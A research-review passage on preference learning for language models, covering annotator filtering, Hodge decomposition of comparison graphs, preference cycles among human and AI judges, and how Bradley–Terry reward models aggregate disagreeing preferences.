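Ghafouri and colleagues found that the ratios vary continuously, with no clear gap between good and bad raters, so any cut-off is arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, which is some evidence that the filter wouldn't remove a particular social group. It would still remove many of the more permissive raters.

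### What removal gains and what it loses

Annotators who click at random or always choose the same side do limited damage if the software randomizes which response appears on each side. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators would prefer A to B, for a margin of 0.4. If ten of the 100 click at random instead, the margin falls to 0.36 on average. Every other margin also shrinks by a tenth, so the expected order doesn't change, and about 23% more labels make up for the lost precision. Ten people who reverse every answer lower the margin twice as much, to 0.32.

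Removing sincere annotators can change which item wins. Suppose 52 annotators prefer A to B and 48 prefer B to A. If a filter removes ten annotators because they disagree with the majority about other items, and all ten prefer A, then B wins by 48 to 42. Collecting more labels won't correct this if the filter keeps removing the same kind of annotator.

Removing annotators who disagree will look like an improvement because it raises measured agreement. If eight of ten annotators agree on every pair and the other two always take the opposite view, two randomly chosen annotators agree 64% of the time. Without the two dissenters, agreement is 100%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, criticizes the standard reliability measures because a project can score higher by removing people who disagree. HelpSteer2's public release, for example, leaves out the pairs with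 high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual labels from its creators to study them.

Minority judgments can contain information that a system trained only on majority labels would not learn. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models to predict how different demographic groups judge the safety of content, and compared each with a model of the majority vote. For most groups, the comparison found content that the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe.

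Filters that rely on agreement can also fail when there are too many bad raters or when bad raters coordinate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the system in which users of the social network X rate corrections to posts. The system's filter removed almost all bad raters until there were too many of them, and then it stopped working. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, even when it still caught many of the bad ones.

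It is safest to remove annotators for behavior that doesn't depend on which items they prefer, such as clicking the same side dozens of times in a row, choosing the same side after the items swap places, or rating two identical answers differently. An annotator who passes these checks but still disagrees with everyone else may have misunderstood the question, so it is worth asking them before deleting their labels.

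## What can the decomposition reveal in feedback collected for language models?

Most feedback datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the decomposition can't measure the quality of the data. The comparison graph for each prompt is a single edge, and the ranking share is 100% whether the annotators read carefully or chose at random. Adding prompts doesn't help, because annotators don't compare responses across prompts.

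If annotators compare every pair of k responses, the graph has k(k − 1)/2 edges. The ranking accounts for k − 1 dimensions and local cycles account for the other (k − 1)(k − 2)/2. With four responses, there are six edges, which give three dimensions for the ranking and three for local cycles. Global cycles can occur only if annotators leave some pairs uncompared.

### What annotators do with four responses

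Even with four responses per prompt, the form of the question may leave no room for cycles.

*PRISM-X* (2026) describes how each participant in PRISM wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four responses to it on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. One person's ratings always form an order, so they can't contain a cycle.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators pick the best of four responses. A vote for A means that A beats B, C and D, but doesn't compare those three with each other. Pooling votes from several annotators fills in the missing pairs but still can't produce a cycle. Suppose five of ten annotators pick A, three pick B and two pick C. The votes are 5 to 3 for A over B, 3 to 2 for B over C and 5 to 2 for A over C. The first two odds multiply to give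 the third (5/3 × 3/2 = 5/2), so the log-odds have zero curl however the annotators would rank the responses they didn't pick. Condorcet's three annotators would each pick a different favorite, producing a three-way tie.

Full rankings keep more information. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The form only allows each person to give a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences can still form a cycle.

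Some labels don't come from direct comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) merges older datasets into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Its largest source, SHP-2, takes comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange and treats a comment as better than an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. These labels follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle either.

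Other projects collect several labels on each pair but compare only two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five annotators per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 pairs, from a pool of 227 annotators. MultiPref has 5,323 prompts, so it averages about two pairs per prompt, and a loop needs at least three.

The table compares six public datasets. HH is an early collection from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

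| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Labels | Annotator identifiers | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 2 | one choice | no | which response one person chose |
| PRISM (2024) | up to 4, then 2 in later turns | one person's ratings | yes | that person's scores |
| MultiPref (2024) | 2 in each pair | four per pair | yes | margin and within-pair disagreement |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 4 | choice of the best, by ten or more people on 2,582 prompts | yes | ranking and disagreement about the best response |
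| LFQA-HP-1M (2026) | 2 or more | mostly derived from vote scores | no for the vote-based labels | ranking |
| CoVal (2026) | 4 | rankings by up to about 20 people | yes | ranking, local cycles, within-pair disagreement and differences between people |

CoVal comes closest to supporting the full decomposition. But it collects rankings, which rule out cycles in one person's preferences, and it has no repeated judgments to separate lasting differences from passing ones.

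Annotator identifiers are most useful when each person labels many comparisons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a participant profile, but the median participant made only 19 comparisons, compared with 67 in Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompt, although MultiPref already had four annotators per pair.

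### Treating models as the items

Because the same models answer many prompts, an analyst can treat the models, rather than their responses, as the items being compared. Every judgment then becomes a label on a pair of models. PRISM's opening turns used 21 models, which form 210 pairs. If participants compared every pair, 20 of the 210 dimensions would belong to the ranking and the other 190 to cycles, even though no prompt had more than four responses.

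The margin between two models is an average over both prompts and voters, so differences among either can produce a cycle. Suppose all voters rank three models ABC on coding, BCA on mathematics and CAB on history. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's cycle, with subjects in place of voters. It arises even though the voters all agree, and it disappears when each subject is analysed separately.

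The choice of prompts can also exaggerate the cycle. If A and B meet only on coding, B and C only on mathematics, and C and A only on history, all three margins are 1. On a website where visitors write their own prompts, each pair of models may face a different mix. Arena votes on the two Pythia models favored different models in different languages, so the preferred model does vary with the type of prompt in practice. The safest check is to have every model answer the same prompts, then calculate the margins separately for each subject and language.

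A cycle among models doesn't prevent a reward model from fitting the data. The reward model scores individual responses, so it can score model A's answers higher on coding and model B's higher on mathematics. Cycles among models matter to someone publishing a leaderboard, but someone training a reward model needs to know about cycles among responses to the same prompt.

### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

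Most published cycle rates are for language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare three models' responses to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare all six pairs of the four responses that RewardBench 2 supplies for each prompt. The Cycle Incidence Rate is the share of prompts on which a judge's preferences, excluding ties, contain at least one cycle.

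| Judge | What the study counts | Rate | Rate from coin tosses without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | three responses with non-transitive preferences | 3.98% to 8.45% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three responses with non-transitive preferences | 20.87% to 22.86% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | four responses with at least one cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | four responses with at least one cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |

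GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the rate expected from guessing. This supports the suggestion by Xu, Ruis and colleagues that it could hardly tell the responses apart and relied on biases such as position. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality, as expected if many cycles came from near ties.

The rates for three and four responses aren't directly comparable. Four responses form four triangles, and without ties, one or two of these are cyclic whenever there is a cycle. A Cycle Incidence Rate of 5.0% then means that between 1.25% and 2.5% of triangles are cyclic. Definitions of a violation also differ. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts every case where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C, which would include a tie between A and C.

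A judge can make many errors and still have a low cycle rate. If the true order of four responses is ABCD, a judge who reverses A and B produces the order BACD, which contains no cycle. A single reversal creates a cycle only when at least one response lies between the two, which is true of three of the six pairs. The other three pairs are neighbors, which judges are most likely to confuse.

The ranking share is even less sensitive to cycles. A judge with no cycles has a share of 83% on four responses. If 5% of prompts contained a cycle, the average share would fall only to between 80% and 82%.

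Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error, but they assume a noise model that leads to this conclusion. Repeating the comparisons would test it, since random cycles should mostly disappear or change direction. Chawla and colleagues collected repeated choices from language models on other tasks and found cycles that noise around a single ranking couldn't explain. Some of the cycles on RewardBench 2 may therefore also persist when the comparisons are repeated.

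### Do the cycles survive averaging?

The cycles largely disappear when researchers average over many prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycle among their average win rates when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. A few cycles appeared when it judged each pair in a single random order. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent enough that comparing every model with one fixed baseline gave rankings that changed with the baseline. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

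Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, built a separate comparison graph for each prompt. They took 80 questions, added four paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 20 models. GPT-5 and a smaller open model, M-Prometheus-14B, each judged all 190 pairs of answers to every version of each question. Each judge's 76,000 comparisons formed 400 complete graphs.

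For both judges, graphs with more cycles of three or four models tended to give rankings further from the one based on Arena votes. This is some evidence that cycles are a sign of unreliable judgments, because the Arena ranking comes from people, not from the judges. But a question that all 20 models answer equally well would produce many cycles and a poor ranking even with a competent judge.

Huang and colleagues then kept, in each subject, the half of the graphs with the fewest cycles. The average distance from the Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the reverse, fell from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for Prometheus. But for GPT-5 on humanities questions, the distance rose from 0.044 to 0.061.

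They also tested whether one score per model was adequate, using four checks, including a cyclic residual based on the work of Jiang and colleagues. With GPT-5 as judge, two of the eight subjects failed at least two checks before filtering, and none did afterward. Even without filtering, the Bradley–Terry model predicted new comparisons slightly better on average than each pair's own past win rate. One score per model was therefore a good summary, although the graphs for individual prompts contained cycles.

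Huang and colleagues warn that a judge with a stable bias, such as a preference for long answers, can produce graphs with few cycles, and the filter will keep those graphs. They add that lasting differences between tasks can leave cycles that no filter should be expected to remove.

### Curl in the effects of presentation order

A judge that reads several responses at once may change its verdict when their order changes. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) applies Hodge decomposition to these order effects. In place of a margin, it uses the change in the judge's output when A comes before B instead of after it. The gradient describes responses that gain from coming early, whatever follows them. The curl describes cycles in which A gains from preceding B, B from preceding C, and C from preceding A.

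The usual remedy is to average over rotations of the list, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each response then appears once in each position, which cancels any advantage of a particular position. But the cycle remains, because two of the favorable conditions hold and one fails in all three orders, so each order contributes to the cycle in the same direction. The reversed orders CBA, BAC and ACB contribute in the opposite direction.

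With four responses, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB solve the problem at no extra cost. Each response still appears in each position once, and the reverse of every order is also in the set.

Yuan and Yuan had five open-weight judges read 500 RewardBench 2 prompts with the four responses in all 24 orders. Averaging over four rotations left between 6.0% and 10.8% of the variance due to order. Averaging over the balanced orders left between 3.3% and 7.7%, and it left less than the rotations did for every judge.

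The reason for the improvement is less certain. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions, a test of whether cycles explained the weakness of rotation was not significant (p = 0.146), and five of the study's eight preregistered tests failed. The balanced orders also remove effects other than cycles. This curl measures sensitivity to order, not preferences between responses, so a judge can have a large order effect of this kind and still rank the responses transitively once the orders are averaged.

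### Cycles in people's choices

Equivalent measurements on people are scarce, and none of these studies provides a cycle rate for people comparing several chatbot responses to the same prompt. The nearest figure comes from *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which examined 892 sets of three arguments on debate topics, with labels on all three pairs in each set. It found that 96.2% of the sets were transitive. About 34 were cycles, compared with the 223 expected if each label were a coin toss. This 3.8% cycle rate is slightly below GPT-4-Turbo's lowest, but the tasks are too different to show that people are more consistent than AI judges.

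*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such sets of three to measure one annotator's consistency, because this doesn't require a second session. It assumes that the annotator applies fixed criteria throughout. The memory study repeated questions instead, but it couldn't measure cycles because it had only two responses per query. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* then used only the "much better" judgments to test models, because the "slightly better" ones were so unstable. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close comparisons, where cycles are most likely.

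CoVal makes a direct calculation possible. One prompt in the public data asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs several considerations, B defends personal choice, C appeals to cultural tradition and D argues that people should stop. Fourteen participants ranked the four by personal preference:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Tie | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
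| A and B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A and D | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B and D | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| C and D | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.71 |

The HodgeRank scores are 0.41 for A, 0.38 for B, −0.18 for C and −0.61 for D. The ranking share is 94%, compared with a chance average of 50%, and there is no majority cycle. If ties are labeled 0, the labels have a total energy of 79, of which the ranking accounts for 39.8, local cycles for 2.3 and within-pair disagreement for 36.9. The ranking share excludes this disagreement, which is nearly half the energy. About a third of it is over A and B. The group clearly prefers A and B to C and D but has no clear favorite between them.

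The participants also ranked the responses by what would be best for the world. One ranked C first by personal preference but last by this criterion. If the form had only asked which response was better, this person could reasonably have given either order.

One prompt isn't enough to show how common cycles are. But CoVal has 986 prompts, so researchers could calculate a rate for people without collecting new labels.

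### The smallest design that separates the components

The earlier example, with five items and six pairs, is the smallest comparison graph that can have all three Hodge components. It contains one triangle and one loop of four. Four items aren't enough, because a loop of four with no comparison across it contains no triangle.

Each annotator labels the six pairs, says how strong each preference is, and later labels them again with the sides swapped. That makes 12 labels per annotator. If preference and position bias add together as in the mixed-effects model, the 12 labels divide up as follows:

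| What the labels estimate | Five responses, six of the ten pairs | Four responses, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's ranking | 4 | 3 |
| Local cycles | 1 | 3 |
| Global cycles | 1 | 0 |
| Position bias | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

A second annotator lets the analyst also separate what the two share from how they differ, which brings the minimum to 24 labels. For chatbot feedback, four responses are the better choice. Both designs need the same number of labels, and the other design has a global component only because annotators skipped four pairs.

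Two annotators are enough for the algebra but give very imprecise estimates. Thirty is more realistic and means 360 labels for one prompt with four responses. Suppose the 30 split equally into Condorcet's three camps over A, B and C, and all rank D last. If we count only which response each person chose, the first round of labels puts 10 units of energy into local cycles. Labels decided by coin toss would put 3 units there on average, and 10 or more only about 2% of the time, so the cycle would be distinguishable from chance.

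The second round provides 180 repeats with the sides swapped, which help separate lasting preferences from random clicking and position bias. The rounds should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers, and the form should hide their earlier choices, as it did in the memory study.

At 360 labels per prompt, doing this for a whole dataset is impractical. A sample of 50 prompts would take 18,000 labels, less than a tenth of the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. Having each person rank the four responses twice would also take much less work, with 60 rankings per prompt instead of 360 separate choices. But rankings can't reveal cycles in one person's preferences, so studying those requires asking about the pairs one at a time.

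## What does a reward model do with preferences that no ranking fits?

A reward model gives each response one score, so it can keep only a ranking of the responses and the distances between them. It loses any majority cycle. It can also lose a majority ranking that scores could have represented, because fitting one set of scores to annotators who disagree means choosing how to combine their preferences.

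Take the earlier case of five annotators who showed the weakness of Borda's rule, and scale it up to a large population in which 60% rank three responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA:

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Margin | Margin fitted by HodgeRank | Share predicted by the best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.2 | −0.133 | 42% |
| B and C | 100% | 1 | 0.667 | 82% |
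| A and C | 60% | 0.2 | 0.533 | 78% |

HodgeRank again gives A, B and C scores of 0.133, 0.267 and −0.4. Bradley–Terry gives them 0.31, 0.62 and −0.93. Both methods rank B first, although a majority prefers A to each alternative.

The majority preferences here are transitive, so a cycle isn't the cause. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that whenever majority preferences are transitive, some set of scores agrees with every majority. Here, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would agree with all of them. The Bradley–Terry model gives different scores because it fits the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

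### Borda's rule in preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they have in mind. The paper proves that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. HodgeRank also ranks responses by Borda count when every pair has equally many labels.

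Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

Σ_j P(i preferred to j) = Σ_j 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

The left-hand side is the sum of the observed shares for response i, and the right-hand side is the sum of the predicted shares. For A, the observed shares are 60% and 60%, and the predicted shares are 42% and 78%, so both sides equal 120%. The right-hand side rises with θ_i, so the response with the larger observed total must have the higher score. The identity is much older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking, and then to Bradley and Terry.

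The theorem assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores during training. Without the penalty, a response that always wins would get an infinite score.

Changing how the pairs are sampled can change which response gets the highest reward, even if nobody's preferences change. In the 60/40 population, if A and B are sampled equally often, B gets the highest reward when C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and A gets it when C makes up less. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The problem remains even with unlimited labels.

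This matters in practice because chatbots often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. The correction requires the developer to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

Real reward models also break the condition that any response can get any score, since they compute all scores from shared parameters. Sharing parameters lets them score new responses, but it can make the aggregation worse than Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

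Annotators can also manipulate Borda's rule by answering strategically. If the 60% who rank the responses ABC pretend to rank them ACB, A's average share of the votes stays at 60%, while B's falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises from 20% to 50%. A then gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to do this.

### Labels that recover the majority's choice

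A response that a majority prefers to each alternative is a Condorcet winner, as A is in the 60/40 population. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) proves that a reward model does put the Condorcet winner first if every pair of responses has exactly one label. The paper offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, where a second label on each pair would double the labeling cost. With one label per pair, every margin is 1 or −1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. Ranking by the number of wins is the Copeland rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first.

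But the theorem concerns the winner among the collected labels, who may not be the winner in the population. If a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the 60/40 population, the results are:

| Labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% |
| B beats A and C | 40% |
| The three labels form a cycle | 24% |

So with these labels, B wins slightly more often than A. If one random person labels all three pairs, A wins 60% of the time, which is the chance of drawing someone who prefers A. Single labels on many similar prompts may not help either. If the reward model can't distinguish the prompts, the labels average back to 60% and 40%, and the model ranks by Borda's rule again.

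Xiao and colleagues also propose a version for data with several labels on each pair. It replaces each pair's labels with a single label for the response the majority prefers, and the reward model then follows the Copeland rule for the whole group. In the 60/40 population, A gets two wins, B gets one and C gets none. If only five randomly chosen people label every pair, A comes first 68% of the time.

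Many developers take a majority vote before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 60–40 split and a unanimous vote then become the same label. When the majorities form a three-way cycle, each response has one win, so the scores tie even if the majorities differ in size. Without the majority vote, the scores tie only if the three margins are equal.

### When strength of preference matters

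Neither Borda's rule nor the Copeland rule accounts for how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the ABC group scores A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, and the BCA group scores them at 1, 3 and 2. The averages are 2.2, 2.4 and 1.4, so B is best on average. If the ABC group scores A at 10 instead of 3, A's average rises to 6.4 and A becomes best. People who always choose the response they score higher give the same labels in both cases, so nobody can recover the averages from the labels.

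Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit on anonymous comparisons. They also show that Borda's rule does give the same order as the average if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. That is plausible for momentary lapses, but not for groups with opposing interests. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly have high incomes. The majority slightly prefers not to read about a grant for low-income students, for whom the information is very valuable. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot not to mention the grant.

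Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model serving a mixed population should maximize the average reward. Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. Changing one of those constants can change the result of a rule that protects the worst-off group or multiplies the groups' scores, but it doesn't change how a weighted sum orders the options. Weighting each person equally then gives the average.

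Average reward and Borda's rule can rank the same options differently, as in an example where three equal groups choose the length of a summary. One group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Borda's rule narrowly puts medium first, because people would choose a medium summary over either alternative 50.3% of the time.

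Learning the average requires knowing which labels came from the same person or type of person. Shirali and colleagues find that even a second comparison from each annotator improves the approximation, because it gives information about how much reward differences vary between people. If every type of annotator labels every comparison, an exact method can train the chatbot without a reward model. However, this method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method of this kind can use the others. To use all the data, a developer has to train separate reward models, which is similar to estimating each annotator's own scores.

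The average gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Under a logistic model, people who answer more consistently also get larger score differences, whether or not they care more, so an average of fitted scores can favor them over the people with the most at stake.

When nobody recorded the hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's HH data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. With one version of their model, this fell to 13% when responses were scored by the bottom 1% of their range.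 Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Wide ranges identified responses on which the two criteria conflicted, although the model never received the criterion as an input. Scoring responses by the bottom of their range suits safety, where one serious objection should count heavily, better than it suits differences in taste.

### Removing cycles before training

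Another approach is to treat cycles as errors and delete them. Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, combines the choices of several AI judges. An earlier version of the study, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), sets out the steps:

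1. Add up the judges' preferences on each pair, and draw an arrow from the preferred response to the other one.
2. Remove arrows until no cycle remains, keeping the total weight of the removed arrows as small as possible.
3. Rank each response by how many others the remaining arrows lead to.

Finding the lightest set of arrows to remove is the same problem as finding a Kemeny ranking, so Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation. The 60/40 population has no majority cycle, so the method removes nothing and ranks A first.

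Hu and colleagues found cycles to remove on 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions when GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question. These rates are below chance, since a judge who tossed coins to compare ten answers would produce a cycle almost every time. All ten answers came from one model, so many were probably about equally good.

The method was then used to pick the best of ten answers. Removing the cycles raised the average score over five tests from 54.9% to 56.1% for three small judges pooled together, and from 53.1% to 55.0% for a single large judge. Most of these tests have correct answers, so a judge whose preferences form a cycle has made at least one mistake.

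Hu and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the true preferences given enough judges. The proof assumes that the true preferences contain no cycle and that each judge reverses any given preference with a probability below one half. Condorcet's three camps break the first assumption. Their three arrows have equal weight, so the method has to delete one arbitrarily. This removes a preference that two thirds of the people hold and leaves training data with a clear ranking that the group doesn't have.

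### Adding a cyclic term

A model can represent a cycle if it predicts the result of each pair without first reducing each response to one number. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each response i a vector v_i and predicts the log-odds

s_ij = v_iᵀ W v_j

where W is a matrix with Wᵀ = −W, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. With two-dimensional vectors, s_ij is the length of v_i times the length of v_j times the sine of the angle from one to the other. If A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount.

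On four datasets built to contain cycles, this model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. The gap comes almost entirely from how the datasets were built, because any ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, argue that the General Preference Model has trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. In two dimensions it can't represent one, because the members of the cycle point in all directions and any vector loses to some of them. They also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which the model can't represent such a response, but their proof doesn't establish this. The proof covers only one arrangement of the cycle's vectors, and a four-dimensional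 arrangement given elsewhere in it represents the same cycle and allows a response that beats every member.

Their own model, Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, adds an ordinary score to the cyclic term:

s_ij = θ_i − θ_j + v_iᵀ W v_j

On a complete graph with equal weights, this is a Hodge decomposition of the log-odds if the response vectors for a prompt average to zero. The cyclic term then sums to zero over each response's opponents, so it has zero divergence and contains no ranking.

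The trained model doesn't meet this condition. Huang, Li and colleagues force every vector to have length 1, but this doesn't make the vectors cancel out. In one trained model the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), with a length of 0.53. They acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore contain part of the ranking. If the vectors are spread evenly in both directions around that average, the ranking accounts for about 44% of the term's energy.

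There is an exact correction. If m is the average vector, then

v_iᵀ W v_j = (v_i − m)ᵀ W (v_j − m) + v_iᵀ W m − v_jᵀ W m

The last two terms are the difference between two numbers, one for each response, so they belong in the scores. The average must be over responses to the same prompt, since vectors that cancel out over the whole dataset may still point the same way within each prompt.

### Does the cyclic term learn from cycles?

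Huang, Li and colleagues trained the models on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. Each entry has only one pair of responses, so a cycle could appear only if the same prompt occurred in at least three entries whose pairs were linked by shared responses. They report observing no cycles in this dataset. With one pair per prompt, ordinary scores can fit every label.

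They did train on cycles in a separate experiment, but constructed those cycles themselves. They took responses with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and used a different quality to decide each comparison. Response A might beat B on helpfulness, B might beat C on honesty, and C might beat A on truthfulness. If the data recorded which quality decided each comparison, three ordinary rankings, one for each quality, would explain the cycle. The experiment shows that the model can fit a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain one.

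The main results are for RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the correct answer among four:

| Model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, better version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, better version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The hybrid model has the highest average for both base models, but the differences are small. The sampling error of each average is a little over one percentage point, although the error of a difference between two models on the same prompts is smaller. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasize the part of the test in which several answers are equally correct, where the hybrid model leads Bradley–Terry by 2.0 points with Gemma and 1.0 with Llama. Scores in this part move in steps of 1/102, so the lead is two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

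Putting the correct answer first doesn't require a cycle, so the gains could come from the extra parameters. Huang, Li and colleagues ran ablations, but these don't settle the question. They removed one feature of the model at a time: the prompt-dependent strength of the cyclic term, the limit on the scores, or the fixed vector length. Performance fell in nine of the 12 tests and rose in three. The best Llama result, 71.3%, came from a version without the fixed vector length, which was meant to keep the cyclic term from encoding a ranking. A more informative test would replace the cyclic term with one that has the same number of parameters but can't form cycles.

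The chatbot training results point away from cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues trained a chatbot in three rounds and changed the weights of the two components between rounds:

| Round | Weight of the ranking term | Weight of the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

With the Gemma preference model, this schedule produced the study's best win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 44.75% after correcting for length, 1.75 points higher than with constant weights. With the Llama preference model, it gave 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 38.7% for the reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic term. The chatbot did best when the cyclic term had less than half its normal weight. Huang, Li and colleagues interpret these results as a reason to teach general quality before finer preferences, but one would also expect them if the cyclic term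 were mostly noise.

Even if the training data contained cycles, the term couldn't show where they came from. *REBEL* (2024) mentions two well-known sources: pooling different groups of people and judging different pairs on different features. Suppose one population consists of Condorcet's three equal camps. In another, everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses according to each preference only 67% of the time. The choice rates are identical, so the hybrid model fits the same scores and vectors to both. Yet a developer could satisfy everyone in the first population by giving each camp its favorite response, while no one in the second has a favorite.

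A cycle above the two-thirds limit that Regenwetter and colleagues test would show that some annotators had cyclic preferences, but only if the same mix of people labels every pair. This is hard to verify without annotator identifiers.

### Keeping several rankings

If cycles come from combining the preferences of people who want different things, keeping several rankings may be better than modeling the cycle. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Decomposed Reward Models. The method represents each response as a vector taken from inside a language model and, for 550,000 comparisons, subtracts the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction gives a way to score responses. For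 a new user, the method weights 100 directions by how well each predicts a few of that user's choices.

The method still gives each user one score per response, so it can't represent a cycle in one person's preferences. But it can give Condorcet's three camps three different rankings.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on five criteria, including humor and scientific rigor, with five example comparisons for each:

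| Base model | One score for everyone | 100 random directions, better version | 100 PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

Random directions achieve almost three quarters of the improvement with Gemma and about a third with Llama, so most of Gemma's improvement comes from adapting to the examples. Each "user" here is a single criterion, and a real person who cares about several at once could be harder to fit from five choices.

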